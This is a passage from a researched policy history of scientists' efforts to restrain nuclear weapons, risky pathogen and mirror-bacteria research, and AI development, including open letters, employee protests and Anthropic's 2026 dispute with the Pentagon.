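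In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to stop Soviet missiles from space. It appealed to some of the same fears as the freeze campaign, because it promised to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". Physicists at Cornell University and the University of Illinois answered with a pledge not to seek or accept SDI money. Several thousand scientists and engineers signed it in 1985 and 1986, including many professors in the leading physics departments.

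If the argument from scarce labour is right, a collective refusal like this one, by people who kept their jobs, should work better than individual resignations. But the pledge seems to have had little effect on the programme. Most SDI money went to companies and weapons laboratories, whose staff were willing to do the work, and Congress kept providing billions of dollars, though less than Reagan requested. Many of the signers had also never worked on missile defence, which made them expert outsiders rather than builders. The pledge did make it harder for officials to claim that leading physicists supported SDI.

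### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

Soviet scientists could influence policy more directly. Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist who had worked on high-powered lasers, became a close adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev. He and Roald Sagdeev, who ran the Soviet space research institute, led a committee of scientists that argued against copying SDI. In its studies, the committee recommended cheap countermeasures instead, the kind of response Bethe and Garwin had predicted from an opponent.

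Gorbachev announced a halt to Soviet nuclear testing from 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima, and extended it through 1986. Reagan did not join him. Velikhov wanted to show that outsiders could check whether the Soviet Union was keeping its word. In May 1986 he agreed with the Natural Resources Defense Council, the American environmental group that had petitioned over recombinant DNA ten years earlier, to set up seismic stations around both countries' test sites. Thomas Cochran, a physicist on the group's staff, came up with the American half of the plan.

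American seismologists reached Kazakhstan on 9 July with instruments that recorded higher frequencies than earthquake researchers normally used. Earthquakes produce relatively little energy at those frequencies, so small explosions stand out. In 1979 a Norwegian array had detected a half-kiloton test in Kazakhstan this way, although an earthquake hid it at lower frequencies. The stations addressed the problem of telling small tests from earthquakes, which had kept underground tests out of the 1963 treaty. By admitting the seismologists, the Soviet government accepted the kind of foreign observers that Khrushchev had refused.

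In August 1986 the US House of Representatives voted to suspend tests above one kiloton if the Soviet Union did the same. Von Hippel and colleagues credit the Soviet display of openness with a "dramatic impact" on the House, but they took part in the project and have an interest in its success. Many representatives also already favoured restraint, and the House had passed a non-binding freeze resolution in 1983. The Senate did not agree to a halt until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. That year's law also required the president to negotiate a complete ban, and diplomats finished the treaty in 1996.

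The joint stations required scientists who trusted one another, a campaign group willing to pay, and a Soviet leader who would let the Americans in. Mass protest could not have produced the stations, and the two governments had failed for decades to agree on anything similar. The categories of scientist and campaigner had also partly merged by then, since Cochran was a physicist working for a campaign group.

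### Movements, experts or superpower interests

Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the disarmament movement, thinks public opinion was the critical factor in governments' decisions to limit nuclear weapons, according to the Wilson Center's *Confronting the Bomb*. He uses American, Western European and former Communist documents, some of which show that the Carter and Reagan administrations tracked the movement's size and mood. Such records are good evidence that officials worried about protesters, but weaker evidence that protesters changed policy. Wittner also observes that the movement's peaks coincided with more vigorous arms control. Dangerous moments in the Cold War might explain both, since they frightened the public and leaders. In *Problems and Opportunities in Researching Nuclear Disarmament Movements* (Wittner, 2011), he acknowledges that the movement's effect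 on policy is difficult to assess.

Matthew Evangelista puts more weight on contacts between scientists across the Iron Curtain. His *Unarmed forces* (Evangelista, 1999) relies on Russian archives and on interviews with activists and policymakers. In *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023), he quotes a 1972 report from the archives, written for the Soviet Academy of Sciences, which credits Pugwash with proposals that led to six agreements, including the test ban and the ABM Treaty. But the report comes from the papers of a leading Soviet participant in Pugwash, who had an interest in telling the Academy that the meetings were worthwhile. Notes of a 1994 conversation, in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, report that the Soviet archives contained less than Evangelista might have hoped.

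Evangelista's explanation of why scientists succeeded in Moscow is more persuasive than the Academy's list. Power there was so concentrated that an adviser who convinced one leader could change policy, while American scientists had to compete with many other groups. After 1989, Soviet reforms let campaigners speak more easily but made them less effective, as he argues in *The paradox of state strength*.

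Adler makes a claim about an earlier step, that experts made arms control a respectable idea before governments negotiated over it. His sources, which include published writings, congressional testimony and interviews, clearly show that American experts held these ideas before officials adopted them. They are weaker evidence of Soviet motives, because he published in 1992, when researchers were only beginning to gain access to Soviet archives. He also found that the experts were split into several factions that united against common rivals, so a group may not need complete agreement to be influential.

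Sceptics credit the superpowers' own interests. Some say Reagan's military spending forced the Soviet Union to give way. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue more carefully that Soviet leaders retreated because their economy was falling behind. The evidence for this view includes economic comparisons and the recollections of former officials, some from a conference whose record Wohlforth edited. For the 1963 treaty, the sceptics' best support is Burr and Montford's collection of declassified American documents, which often discuss China and the spread of nuclear weapons.

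In *Explaining the Cold War's end*, Evangelista (2014) accepts that economic decline played a role. It is less clear that decline determined what Gorbachev did. A poorer Soviet Union had good reason to avoid a race in space weapons, but it could have stopped nuclear testing without inviting American seismologists to Kazakhstan. National interest explains why leaders wanted to get out of the arms race, and the scientists' contacts help to explain how they chose to do it. Similarly, Wittner is more convincing about when governments felt they had to negotiate than about what they agreed to.

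### Treaties, money and working habits

| Change | Kind of outcome | Whose action came first | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of American, British and Soviet tests above ground, 1963 | Regulation | Scientists who publicised fallout, then mass movements | Strong, though Kennedy also wanted to contain China |
| Exemption for underground tests, 1963 | Regulation | Weapons laboratories and military leaders, with Soviet resistance to inspection | Strong |
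| Removal of missile defence sites from cities, 1969 | Funding | Residents, with help from local physicists | Strong |
| Limits on missile defence, 1972 | Regulation | American experts, then their Soviet contacts | Moderate, because both governments had other reasons |
| Halt to American testing, 1992 | Regulation | Campaigners, scientists and Gorbachev | Moderate, because the Cold War had ended |

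Funding was the hardest of the three outcomes to change. Residents forced the government to spend its missile defence money elsewhere but could not stop the spending, and Safeguard survived the Senate on a tied vote. SDI continued despite the physicists' pledge, and the laboratories received funds for underground testing for almost 30 years after the treaty.

Working norms changed more. In 1945 a Manhattan Project scientist who discussed bombs with a Soviet colleague would have committed a crime. In 1989 American and Soviet physicists measured radiation from a nuclear warhead aboard a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea to learn how inspectors might detect such weapons. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has not entered into force because nine of the countries that must ratify it, including the United States, have not done so. But Von Hippel and colleagues report that every nuclear-armed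 country except North Korea has complied with it since 1998.

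## Gain-of-function research and mirror bacteria

Most of the scientists who spoke publicly about missile defence in 1969 opposed it. In the dispute that began in 2011 over experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, most of the scientists who did such work defended it, and the leading critics came from neighbouring fields. Neither side had a mass movement behind it. Strong political pressure arrived only with Covid-19, so we can compare how a divided profession handled warnings from its own members before the pandemic with what politicians did afterwards.

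### Two papers on bird flu

H5N1 avian influenza had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. In 2011 two laboratories altered the virus so it could pass through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. Ron Fouchier led one, at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. They wanted to know which changes in wild viruses should worry health officials. Fouchier told the journal *Science* that his virus was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", but he thought making it was justified.

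Both groups submitted papers to journals, whose editors asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, to review them. The board had no power to stop publication. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, recounts that it first advised the journals to leave out details that might help someone cause harm. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, nobody had previously withheld results from a publicly funded project at that stage because of possible misuse. In March 2012, after seeing revised versions, the board voted for full publication of both papers, unanimously for Kawaoka's and 12–6 for Fouchier's.

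The board had proposed a system for reviewing such research in 2007, but *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* reports that officials had still not responded to the proposal when the flu papers appeared. The government adopted a version of it soon after the board's vote in March 2012. Expert advice had little effect for more than four years, until a public scare gave officials a reason to use it, much as Haas's account of expert influence would predict.

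The researchers also restrained themselves. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in experiments that might make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals, which they extended and then ended after a year. Baskin and colleagues, who treat Asilomar as the model of self-regulation, wrote in 2016 that nobody had repeated its openness to other disciplines, the media and the public. Paul Berg had called for a pause because he feared the experiments, while the flu researchers wanted time to answer their critics and defended the safety of their work in the same statement that announced the pause. This partly fits the pre-emption thesis, although no legislature was then close to banning the work.

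A month after the pause ended, the US Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, set seven conditions for funding these H5N1 experiments. NIH had shown flu researchers a draft beforehand. The first condition, which Epstein considers the most important, required that the virus be one that could arise through natural evolution. Studying such a virus could help people prepare for it, but making one that would never arise naturally creates a danger with little to gain. The department extended the rules to a second bird flu, H7N9, later in 2013.

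### Laboratory accidents and the 2014 funding pause

In 2014, leading US government laboratories reported that their staff had shipped live anthrax bacteria they believed were dead, contaminated a mild bird flu sample with H5N1, and found forgotten vials of smallpox virus. None of these accidents involved an experiment to enhance a pathogen, but they weakened flu researchers' main assurance that good laboratories could contain dangerous viruses.

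In July the Cambridge Working Group, a group of scientists, urged researchers to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone had measured the risks and benefits objectively and compared the work with safer methods. One of its leaders, Marc Lipsitch, was an epidemiologist who did not make enhanced viruses, so he was an expert outsider. A rival group, Scientists for Science, answered that the work was essential and that researchers could do it safely. Its members included Fouchier and Kawaoka.

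The two sides' estimates of the risk differed by a factor of more than a million. Lipsitch and a colleague, Thomas Inglesby, estimated in 2014 that each year of such flu research in one laboratory carried a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. For ten laboratories working for ten years, the risk would be about 1% to 10%. Fouchier replied that, with the precautions in his own laboratory, an accident of this kind would be likely to happen far less than once in 33 billion years. The estimates differed mainly because Lipsitch and Inglesby used accident records from many laboratories, while Fouchier adjusted for the safeguards in his. An official without training in virology had no obvious way to choose between the estimates.

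On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. Francis Collins, then NIH's director, later said that the pause had halted 21 projects and that NIH had exempted ten of them. The government also commissioned an assessment of the research's risks and benefits.

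This was close to what the Cambridge Working Group had requested three months earlier. But Epstein describes the pause as a response to the accidents, and the government might have acted without the group. Lipsitch and his colleagues connected the accidents to enhanced viruses, even though no enhanced virus had escaped, so they probably had more influence on what the government paused than on its decision to act.

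### A review system that saw four projects

The assessment took until 2016. The biosecurity board then recommended extra review for any project likely to produce a pathogen that was both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. Earlier rules had listed particular viruses, while the new definition depended only on what an experiment might create. The White House issued guidance along these lines in January 2017, and the health department lifted its funding pause that December, when its own version of the guidance was ready.

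Some researchers objected to having to say what an experiment was "reasonably anticipated" to produce, since the point of an experiment is to find out. Epstein answers that a safety review has to come before the work, so somebody must predict the result.

The system reviewed four projects in seven years. Reviewers approved the first two, both frozen by the 2014 pause, after the projects were changed. They allowed only the less risky parts of a third and rejected a fourth in 2024. Epstein writes that the small number surprised people who had helped write the policy. It is also hard to reconcile with a survey of biosafety professionals, in which 63 of 361 respondents (17%) said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Either many respondents misunderstood the definition, or most of the research never reached the reviewers.

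The referral process was a weak point. A committee above NIH decided whether a risky project could receive money, but NIH largely decided which of its projects the committee saw. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, notes in *High Risk Research* (2026) that in 2023 it recommended standard terms for identifying these projects and more public information about the reviews. The health department had done neither by December 2025.

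### Covid-19 turns a dispute among scientists into a political one

The Covid-19 pandemic began in Wuhan, China, where the Wuhan Institute of Virology studied and modified bat coronaviruses, partly with NIH money. NIH says the viruses in the project it funded were too different from the pandemic virus to have been its source. Many virologists think the pandemic virus came from animals at a market. Epstein finds no definitive evidence for either origin.

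The suspicion was enough to change the politics. On 20 July 2021 Senator Rand Paul accused Anthony Fauci, who directed NIH's infectious disease institute, of having funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, and Fauci denied it. Epstein explains that the two men were using the term differently. Paul meant any work that made a virus more harmful, which the Wuhan work had done. Fauci meant work that required the special review, and NIH had decided that the Wuhan grant did not. The narrow definition had spared most virologists from review, but it now made NIH, their funder, look evasive.

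Congress first passed a law on these pathogens in December 2022, when it told the White House science office to set a policy for reviewing federally funded research on them. The biosecurity board recommended a wider definition, and virologists protested that its proposals would leave the country more vulnerable to outbreaks. The May 2024 policy covered more research than the old rules. It was still narrower than a 2023 proposal that had alarmed many scientists, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus and called it clearer than the old guidance, but regretted how little the government would tell the public about the risky projects.

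Both the builders and their expert critics had therefore influenced the 2024 policy, and neither side was very unhappy with it. But according to Reason (2025), the Trump administration suspended the policy before it took effect. On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to write a stricter policy and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime.

NIH (2025) told its grant holders in June that it would accept no requests for exceptions. It then suspended more than 40 awards. The campaign organisation Treatment Action Group counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among them, and reported that an NIH official had flagged 172 more awards for possible suspension. Tuberculosis kills many people, but it spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, so this research differed from the experiments that had divided flu researchers in 2012. On 29 July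 the American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) protested on behalf of 40 organisations that NIH had suspended research "long recognized as essential to public health".

Senator Paul also introduced a bill to create a board outside the funding agencies that would oversee risky research. A Senate committee approved it 11 to 2 in July 2025. The Washington Examiner's *Rand Paul pandemic research bill breezes through Senate homeland security committee* (2025) reports that the previous version also passed in committee but never received a vote in the full Senate. AIP's tracker, *Risky Research Review Act of 2025* (2025), lists no action on the new bill after the committee's vote. Six years after the pandemic began, politicians had changed the use of federal money but had not persuaded Congress to regulate the experiments themselves.

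The order called for the replacement policy within 120 days, but the government issued it on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late and five years after Paul and Fauci's argument. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that could have serious consequences for society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or infect new hosts. A new independent body will review borderline proposals. Violators may lose their current grants and be barred from federal life science funding for up to five years.

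In NIH's announcement of the policy (2026), its director, Jay Bhattacharya, tied the ban to a pledge he had made at his confirmation hearing. NIH counts as a builder because it is a funder, but Bhattacharya was a health economist whom Trump had appointed, so an election had put an outsider in charge of one of the main builders. In mid-November 2026, Harvard Medical School's list of research rules, *Immediate*, still described the flagged projects as paused and included no NIH guidance on how to apply the policy.

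### Narrow rules and broad ones

| Rule | Research covered | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 conditions | Experiments expected to let H5N1, and later H7N9, spread through the air between mammals | Review by the health department |
| 2017 framework | Work with pathogens enhanced to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people | Review by the health department |
| 2024 policy, strictest category | Work with pathogens enhanced to spread widely in people and cause at least moderate disease | Review above the funding agency |
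| 2026 policy | Seven outcomes in any agent that can harm people, animals, plants, food or the environment, if the consequences could be serious | No federal funding |

The first three rules concern human pandemics. The fourth is much broader, since its examples of serious consequences include lost trade in a farm product. A project that might let a crop fungus infect a new plant could therefore fall under the same ban as one that made H5N1 contagious. The policy is also less precise than one would expect given its penalties. It forbids the dangerous research in all circumstances, but directs reviewers in a footnote to weigh possible medical benefits. One passage gives agencies 180 days to issue guidance, and another gives them 120.

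Even supporters of tighter control found the policy hard to interpret. Lipsitch said in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) that agencies could apply it in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thought the government intended to discourage infectious disease research in general. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, an officer of the microbiologists' society said the country should spend money on safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting useful work.

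The critics are probably right that the wording is too broad, but the narrow rules had missed dangerous research. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 proposals could create a pandemic pathogen. A narrow rule that flags five proposals, four of them dangerous, is right 80% of the time but misses six dangerous ones. A broad rule that flags 100, nine of them dangerous, is right only 9% of the time but misses just one. Someone who thinks a single accident could kill millions may reasonably prefer the broad rule, while a tuberculosis researcher who has lost a grant will prefer the narrow one.

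Experts also disagree about what this research has achieved, and how much useful research a ban should sacrifice depends on that. GAO found that these experiments had advanced knowledge of how pathogens infect people and spread, but found no broad agreement on how far they had led directly to vaccines or treatments.

Outsiders borrowed from earlier policies when they wrote the 2026 ban. Its seven outcomes are almost the same as the seven in the 2012 dual-use research policy, which grew out of the biosecurity board's proposal. Under the 2012 policy, an experiment needed extra review if it might have one of those effects on one of 15 listed pathogens or toxins. The new policy removed the list and replaced review with a ban. It also copies, almost word for word, a definition from the 2024 policy to test whether research could cause such an outcome. Scientists had supplied the wording, and political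 pressure after Covid-19 determined the rule's scope and penalties. This fits the combination thesis, although many of those scientists opposed how the government used their wording.

### A warning about an organism nobody had made

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which did not exist. Many molecules in living things, including proteins and DNA, can come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each.

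Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shapes of their molecules. The scientists warned that mirror bacteria could therefore evade the defences of people, animals and plants and cause widespread lethal infections. Viruses and other natural enemies of bacteria might also be unable to attack mirror bacteria, so an escaped strain could keep spreading. The scientists thought that building such a bacterium would take at least a decade.

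Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota and one of the authors, had been working towards a mirror cell but gave up that work. Most of the others were outsiders to that work, including immunologists, ecologists and specialists in plant disease, who could judge what an escaped organism might do. The group asked scientists not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to support attempts, unless strong new evidence showed that the organisms would be safe. It did not oppose research on individual mirror molecules, some of which may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

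No group like Scientists for Science formed to defend creating mirror bacteria. In 2025 UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Scientists who met in Manchester that September agreed more easily about the final organism than about the steps towards it, because some of those steps also have harmless uses.

The 2024 policy on pathogens would probably not have covered mirror bacteria. Epstein pointed out that it applied to changes in existing pathogens and to extinct ones, but not to an organism designed from scratch. For federally funded work, a footnote in the 2026 policy adds the creation of mirror organisms to the banned research. The footnote is good evidence that the warning had an effect, because mirror life was not part of the dispute over Wuhan that led to the 2025 order. But the scientists did not need their own political campaign, because the White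 House was already writing a ban for other reasons and could easily include their request.

This consensus had limits. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the new American rules, reports that no government had yet passed a law against mirror life and that scientists disagreed about whether to ban the research now.

### Was restraint easier because little was at stake?

Fouchier and Kawaoka had finished their experiments and written them up before the biosecurity board saw them, and their laboratories depended on continuing the same kind of research. Nobody had made a mirror bacterium, so there was none to publish, patent or defend. A few laboratories gave up a distant goal, while the larger group working on mirror molecules could carry on. The mirror scientists had less to lose, which plausibly explains their quick success and makes their restraint weaker evidence that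 builders will give up something valuable.

Adamala still gave up a line of research. Mirror bacteria might also have been used commercially to produce mirror-image drugs more cheaply than chemists can. But any profits were too remote for a company to have hired lobbyists to protect them.

Besides the low stakes, there are two other possible explanations. The boundary was unusually clear, because an organism built entirely from mirror molecules is easy to tell from any natural one. The government could therefore ban it in a short footnote, whereas officials had spent more than a decade redefining gain-of-function research. The scientists who best understood the danger of mirror bacteria also mostly agreed about it, but in the 2014 gain-of-function debate, experts' estimates of the chance of a pandemic differed by a factor of more than a million.

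These explanations are hard to separate because they reinforce one another. Scientists agree more easily about a danger when nobody's career depends on denying it. A better test will come if one of the intermediate steps becomes profitable, or if a laboratory in a country without a funding ban decides to go further. Until then, nobody can know whether the warning changed what scientists will build, because by their own estimate they could not have built mirror bacteria yet.

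### Changes in money, rules and habits

| Change | Kind of outcome | Whose action came first | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in H5N1 transmission experiments, 2012–13 | Norms | Flu researchers, under criticism from other scientists | Strong, but it was temporary |
| Federal funding pause, 2014–17 | Funding | Expert critics, after accidents at government laboratories | Moderate, because the accidents might have been enough |
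| Narrow review of enhanced pathogens, from 2017 | Funding | The biosecurity board | Strong, though it reached few projects |
| Suspended grants and the federal funding ban, 2025–26 | Funding | Politicians, after Covid-19 | Strong for the ban, with much of the text from earlier scientific advice |
| Abandonment of work towards mirror bacteria, from 2024 | Norms | Would-be builders and expert outsiders | Strong for the few laboratories involved |
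| Mirror organisms in the federal ban, 2026 | Funding | The same scientists, through a policy that politicians had started | Moderate to strong |

Nearly all the changes came through federal funding. The main American policies from 2013 to 2026 applied to research that the government paid for, and the 2026 policy states that stopping privately funded work would take further legislation. As a condition of federal grants, it does require universities to report any dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research they do with other money. Companies that take no federal money are only encouraged to follow the rules, unless they handle a pathogen that a separate law already controls. Epstein suggests extending that law, which covers listed "select agents" such as anthrax, to enhanced pathogens regardless of who funds the work. He warns that courts might find the definition too vague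 for researchers to know what it forbids.

Everyday laboratory practice may change more slowly and more widely. In its *Request for Comment* (2026), NIH proposed replacing the safety guidelines first written for recombinant DNA with a policy for all biological hazards, and promised less paperwork for low-risk work. NIH had consulted researchers, biosafety staff and members of the public before drafting the proposal. The comment period closed in October 2026, while the tuberculosis grants were still suspended.

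## AI researchers' letters, statements and refusals since 2015

AI researchers have tried to restrain their technology by signing public statements and by refusing to do work or to give their companies' consent. Most signers risk little, and a statement can attract thousands of names, but those who refuse put jobs and contracts at risk and may achieve nothing if someone else will do the work.

### From Puerto Rico to a second Asilomar

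The first large statements came out of scientific meetings. According to Belfield, more than 8,000 people signed an open letter that followed a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, calling for safe and beneficial AI and proposing research towards it. Elon Musk gave $10 million for such research the same month, so the letter was at least associated with new funding, though Musk was already worried about AI.

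In July 2015 researchers published a second letter, which opposed weapons that select and kill targets on their own. About 4,500 AI and robotics researchers eventually signed it. Governments had agreed to discuss such weapons in late 2013, months after campaign groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, so the researchers strengthened an existing campaign. Belfield credits them with helping to keep the subject on the diplomatic agenda, but governments did not agree on a ban.

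In January 2017, AI researchers met at Asilomar, the site of the biologists' 1975 conference, and agreed on 23 principles. One was that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Unlike the biologists, the AI researchers named no work to stop, and no major funder enforced their principles. California's legislature endorsed the principles in a nonbinding resolution in 2018.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

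In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign organisation, published a much more specific letter, which asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Musk, who had incorporated an AI company, xAI, two weeks earlier.

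The signers had different aims. Two MIT students, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, interviewed some of them that year and found that many were not worried about human extinction and few expected a pause. Several mainly wanted to slow a commercial race or start a public argument. Musk may also have wanted time to catch up with OpenAI, although nobody has shown that this was his reason.

No pause followed. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he presented this as the company's existing plan. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, and in December it reported that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most of its tests. Unlike the biologists' moratorium of 1974, the letter therefore did not establish even a voluntary norm. But it also asked for much more, since a pause would have stopped work on the main product of several competing companies.

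The heads of those companies did sign the next statement. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, lists Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, among the signers. Nobody from Meta signed. Altman had criticised the March letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause", but the new statement contained no technical detail either, and no requests of the companies. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said a longer text might have obscured the message and drawn objections to small details.

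In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went much further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public supported it. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio signed, along with politicians, religious figures and celebrities. No head of an AI company had signed when the statement appeared, although company leaders had previously said that AI might cause extinction. Several of them were openly trying to build superintelligence.

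### What led to the British summit

The evidence of influence on a government is stronger for the extinction statement than for the others. Within about a day, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said publicly that his government was looking at it "very carefully". A week later he announced an international summit on AI safety. In a speech on 26 October 2023, he read the statement aloud and announced that Britain would set up an AI Safety Institute to test new models. The summit took place at Bletchley Park the following week.

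Sunak's words show that he used the statement to justify his policy, but not that the statement caused it. In April, before the statement, he had announced £100 million for a government taskforce on advanced AI, which became the institute. He had also met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic six days before the statement. Private persuasion by the same builders may have mattered more, and Sunak also wanted Britain to lead in AI. The only link between the March pause letter and the taskforce is that the letter came first.

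The evidence that the letters led to the American institute, which the Biden administration announced during the summit, is weaker still. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI two days earlier, after months of meetings with companies and scientists. One of his aides said that a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had added to his worries. The letters probably helped make the subject respectable, but nobody has traced the institute to a particular letter.

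Neither the British nor the American AI safety institute had the power to stop a company from releasing a model. Both governments renamed their institutes in 2025, replacing "safety" with "security" in Britain and with "standards and innovation" in the United States.

### Project Maven and the value of scarce skills

Employees got a quicker response when they objected to a particular contract. In March 2018 the public learned that Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter against it, and some resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. In October it withdrew from bidding for a large Pentagon cloud contract.

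Besides high salaries, Belfield attributes such successes to Google's reliance on highly skilled staff, whom it needed to run its services and could not easily replace. Google also sold mainly to consumers, so bad publicity could hurt it more than it would hurt a company with a few large clients. He treats employees as veto players because managers and the government needed their consent before AI companies would work widely with the military. Employees had refused, and he thought this had paused the relationship.

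The protest against Project Maven changed who did the work and what Google accepted as proper conduct, but it did not stop the programme or keep the technology from the Pentagon. Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, reports that Amazon and Microsoft took over Google's part. Intelligibberish's *Google Hands the Pentagon Its Entire AI Stack for Classified Work* (2026) instead names Palantir, a defence software company, and puts the programme's eventual size at $13 billion. All three companies may have done some of the work.

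Even the change at Google was temporary. The company removed the weapons and surveillance pledge from its principles in February 2025. On 27 April 2026, more than 600 employees, many of them at DeepMind, asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work. Google signed a contract for such work that afternoon, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The contract allows use for "any lawful government purpose", and The Decoder (2026) reports that legal experts consider its safety clauses non-binding.

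Nolan (2026) contrasts this with 2018 and argues that employees' power has waned. A partial counterexample is that Google left a $100 million contest in February 2026 to develop drone swarms, after an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web (2026). Staff who object to a specific weapon may still succeed, at least in private, even when they cannot stop a general contract.

The best researchers became more expensive between 2018 and 2026, so scarcity alone does not explain the difference between those years. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Employees had also shown great power in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, and more than 700 threatened to take them unless the board resigned. Altman was back within five days.

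The Google protesters of 2026 had neither advantage. They were a small fraction of the workforce, and their letter had about a fifth as many signatures as the one in 2018. Dissent had also become riskier, since Google had fired about 50 people in 2024 after sit-ins against a contract with the Israeli government. Belfield had predicted that universities would train more AI specialists and that a larger workforce might be less united. AI was also doing some of the work by October 2024, when Pichai said it generated more than a quarter of Google's new code.

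The number of willing suppliers probably matters more than any of this. Suppose four companies can do a job and each independently has a 70% chance of refusing it. The chance that all four refuse is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. In practice, refusals are not independent. One company's refusal may encourage employees at other companies, but it also makes the contract more valuable to the companies that remain.

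### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic's managers, not just its staff, refused a Pentagon demand for the right to use its model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and Claude was already in use on classified networks. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) rejected two such uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

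Amodei's exceptions were narrow. He supported foreign intelligence work and partly autonomous weapons, and accepted that fully autonomous ones might eventually prove critical to national defence. He objected that current AI was too unreliable for them, and had offered to help improve it. He wrote that officials had threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to use emergency powers to force it to remove the safeguards. He called the threats contradictory, because the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential.

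Talks failed, and President Trump ordered the federal government to stop working with Anthropic. The Pentagon applied the supply chain label, which bars contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. Altman had just said OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). Within hours of the breakdown, OpenAI made its own deal, and Nolan writes that it seemed to accept the terms Anthropic had refused. The Decoder reports that OpenAI retained full control of its technical safeguards, so it may have kept some of the limits in another form.

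Nearly 900 employees of Google and OpenAI had signed a letter urging their own companies to observe the same two limits. More than 30, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, later filed a legal brief supporting Anthropic. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the company's deal. None of this prevented OpenAI's contract or the one Google signed in April.

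Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the designations unlawful, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing government tasks. It also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation then under way.

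The majority held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. On that reasoning, the US Constitution protects a company's warnings about AI but might not protect its decision to act on them by withholding its product. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

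Anthropic's refusal hurt the company, which makes its stated concern more believable. But it barely changed what the military could do with AI, because the Pentagon had other suppliers. It may even have discouraged other companies from setting limits, since they had seen what happened to Anthropic.

### Weaknesses in encryption

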